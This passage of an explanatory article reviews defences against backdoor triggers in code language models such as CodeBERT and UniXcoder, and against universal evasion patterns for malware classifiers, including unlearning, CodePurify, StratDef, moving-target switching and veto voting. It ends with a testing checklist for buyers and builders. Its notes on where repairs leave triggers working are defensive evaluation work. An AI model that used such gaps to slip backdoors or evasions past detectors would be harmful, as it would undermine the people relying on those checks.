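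Chen and colleagues describe every defence except unlearning as inconsistent, which seems a little harsh on CodePurify. Tested on four tasks with three models each, CodePurify weakened the triggers in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was summarisation with UniXcoder, where the attack success rate rose from 3.0% to 3.6%. But CodePurify still left more than a quarter of the attacks on UniXcoder's defect detector working and lowered that detector's accuracy from 65.6% to 63.2%.

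Unlearning left UniXcoder's accuracy in defect detection unchanged and raised CodeBERT's slightly. In code search, it lowered a standard score for ranking the right snippet near the top by 2.5 to 4.6 points, from about 82. The comparison includes accuracy but not false-alarm rates for the defect detectors, so a repaired detector could flag code as defective more or less often than before without any change in accuracy.

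### Was there a fresh search after the repair?

The low success rates after unlearning apply only to triggers the repair targeted. Chen and colleagues didn't run a new search on the repaired models. They acknowledge that overlooked triggers are likely, given ScanNBT's results, and that an attacker who finds one could succeed about as often as before.

They offer some reasons to trust the comparison anyway. Natural triggers come from the training data and would exist whichever method found them, and other search methods found strong triggers too. Unlearning also beat defences that don't involve trigger inversion. These points show that the weakness is real and that unlearning removes known triggers, but not how many triggers remain.

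Repairs to other models have had mixed results. Bundt and colleagues found new byte sequences that worked on a retrained XDA, but a new search against Labaca-Castro and colleagues' hardened Android network had limited success. Tao and colleagues retrained an image model on small patches, generating new ones throughout training. The success rate of patches fell from 95.0% to 26.9%, and accuracy fell by two points. Triggers that replace part of a picture with part of another still worked every time, and one that changes a picture's style still worked 73.3% of the time. A repair may therefore protect well against one form of trigger but poorly against others.

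Running ScanNBT on the repaired CodeBERT would quickly answer the question for names, since a search on the defect detector takes only about 15 minutes.

### Several models and changing defences

Another defence is to use several models, so that a pattern has to work on more than one. In a moving-target defence, the model in use changes over time. *StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) proposes a version for malware detection that picks a model at random for each file, favouring those that did best in earlier tests.

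Random switching has a limit against a pattern that the attacker already holds. If the defence uses model i with probability pᵢ, and the pattern succeeds on that model at rate rᵢ, the overall success rate is

r = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

This average can't be lower than the rate on the most resistant model. Suppose a pattern succeeds 80%, 30% and 10% of the time on three models. Using each equally often lets through 40% of the altered programs, whereas always using the third would let through 10%. Switching is useful because the defender may not know which model will resist, and the attacker doesn't know which one to search against.

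Rashid and Such tested StratDef in feature space, on Android and Windows malware. They made tailored changes using 11 standard attacks on four stand-in models, then treated as universal any change that had worked in exactly the same form on more than one program. The changes in 1,541 of 4,608 altered Android programs (33%) and 2,217 of 5,640 Windows ones (39%) met this test. This suggests that one change often suits several programs, though the rules on which features an attack could change may also have made repeats more likely.

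StratDef's accuracy against these repeated changes mostly stayed above 90%. Most of the other defences did about as well, including some that used a single model, so switching between models can't explain much of StratDef's accuracy. Only ordinary or weakly defended neural networks and support vector machines (a type of linear or near-linear classifier) did badly, falling below about 40%.

A year later, the same researchers tested several changing defences alongside fixed ones in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. Repeated changes evaded the defences on average 20% of the time on one Android dataset, 3.3% on another and 4.7% on a Windows dataset. The highest evasion rates against any one defence were 77%, 14.1% and 21%, respectively. Tailored attacks evaded the defences much more often.

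The two weakest changing defences, DeepMTD and MTDeep, hardly changed in practice. MTDeep always chose the same one of its models, and DeepMTD replaced its models only after being idle for a while. Rashid and Such recommend combining different types of model, such as decision trees and neural networks, and switching between them on a schedule that users can't influence.

Neither study searched for the strongest universal pattern, so both probably understate how effective one could be. An attack tailored to one program can stop as soon as that program crosses the decision boundary, which leaves little margin for the same changes to work on a different program or model. A search for a universal pattern would favour changes that move many programs well past the boundary.

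Voting is an alternative to switching. In the strictest form, veto voting, one "malicious" vote is enough to flag a file, so a pattern has to fool every model. This resisted attacks well in some tests, but in the 2022 study it flagged up to 25% of benign Android apps. At 25%, a batch of 10,000 files with 100 malicious ones would produce 2,475 false alarms. Even if five models each flag only 2% of benign files, and their errors are independent, veto voting flags 9.6% of them.

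### A test for buyers and builders

A useful test of a classifier, or of a repair to one, would include the following steps.

1. Search for the pattern on one set of programs and measure its success on another, keeping near-copies and members of the same malware family out of both sets at once. Count only programs that the model classified correctly beforehand, and confirm that the altered ones still work. The second set needs to be large: even if none of 300 programs gets through, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

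2. As a control, insert several fixed random patterns of the same kind and length in the same places. If they succeed about as often as the chosen pattern, blocking or unlearning that pattern will help little.

3. After any repair, search again from the beginning with at least as much computing time as before. Include forms of trigger that the repair didn't use, and report success rates for the old and new patterns separately.

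4. Set the detection threshold before and after the repair so that the same share of benign programs, such as 1%, causes false alarms. Then compare how much unaltered malware each version detects. Without this step, a developer could make a detector look robust simply by having it flag more files. For models with many labels, accuracy on unaltered functions can take the place of detection, broken down by label.

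A buyer who can only submit files can do the second and fourth steps, and can test patterns supplied by someone else on new programs. A thorough new search usually needs access to the model's parameters, so the buyer would have to ask the developer or an outside auditor for those results. The product should run with all its components on, because a signature or rule may stop a file that the model misses.

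Labaca-Castro and colleagues' Android experiment comes closest to this standard, and its main gap is the check that altered apps still worked.
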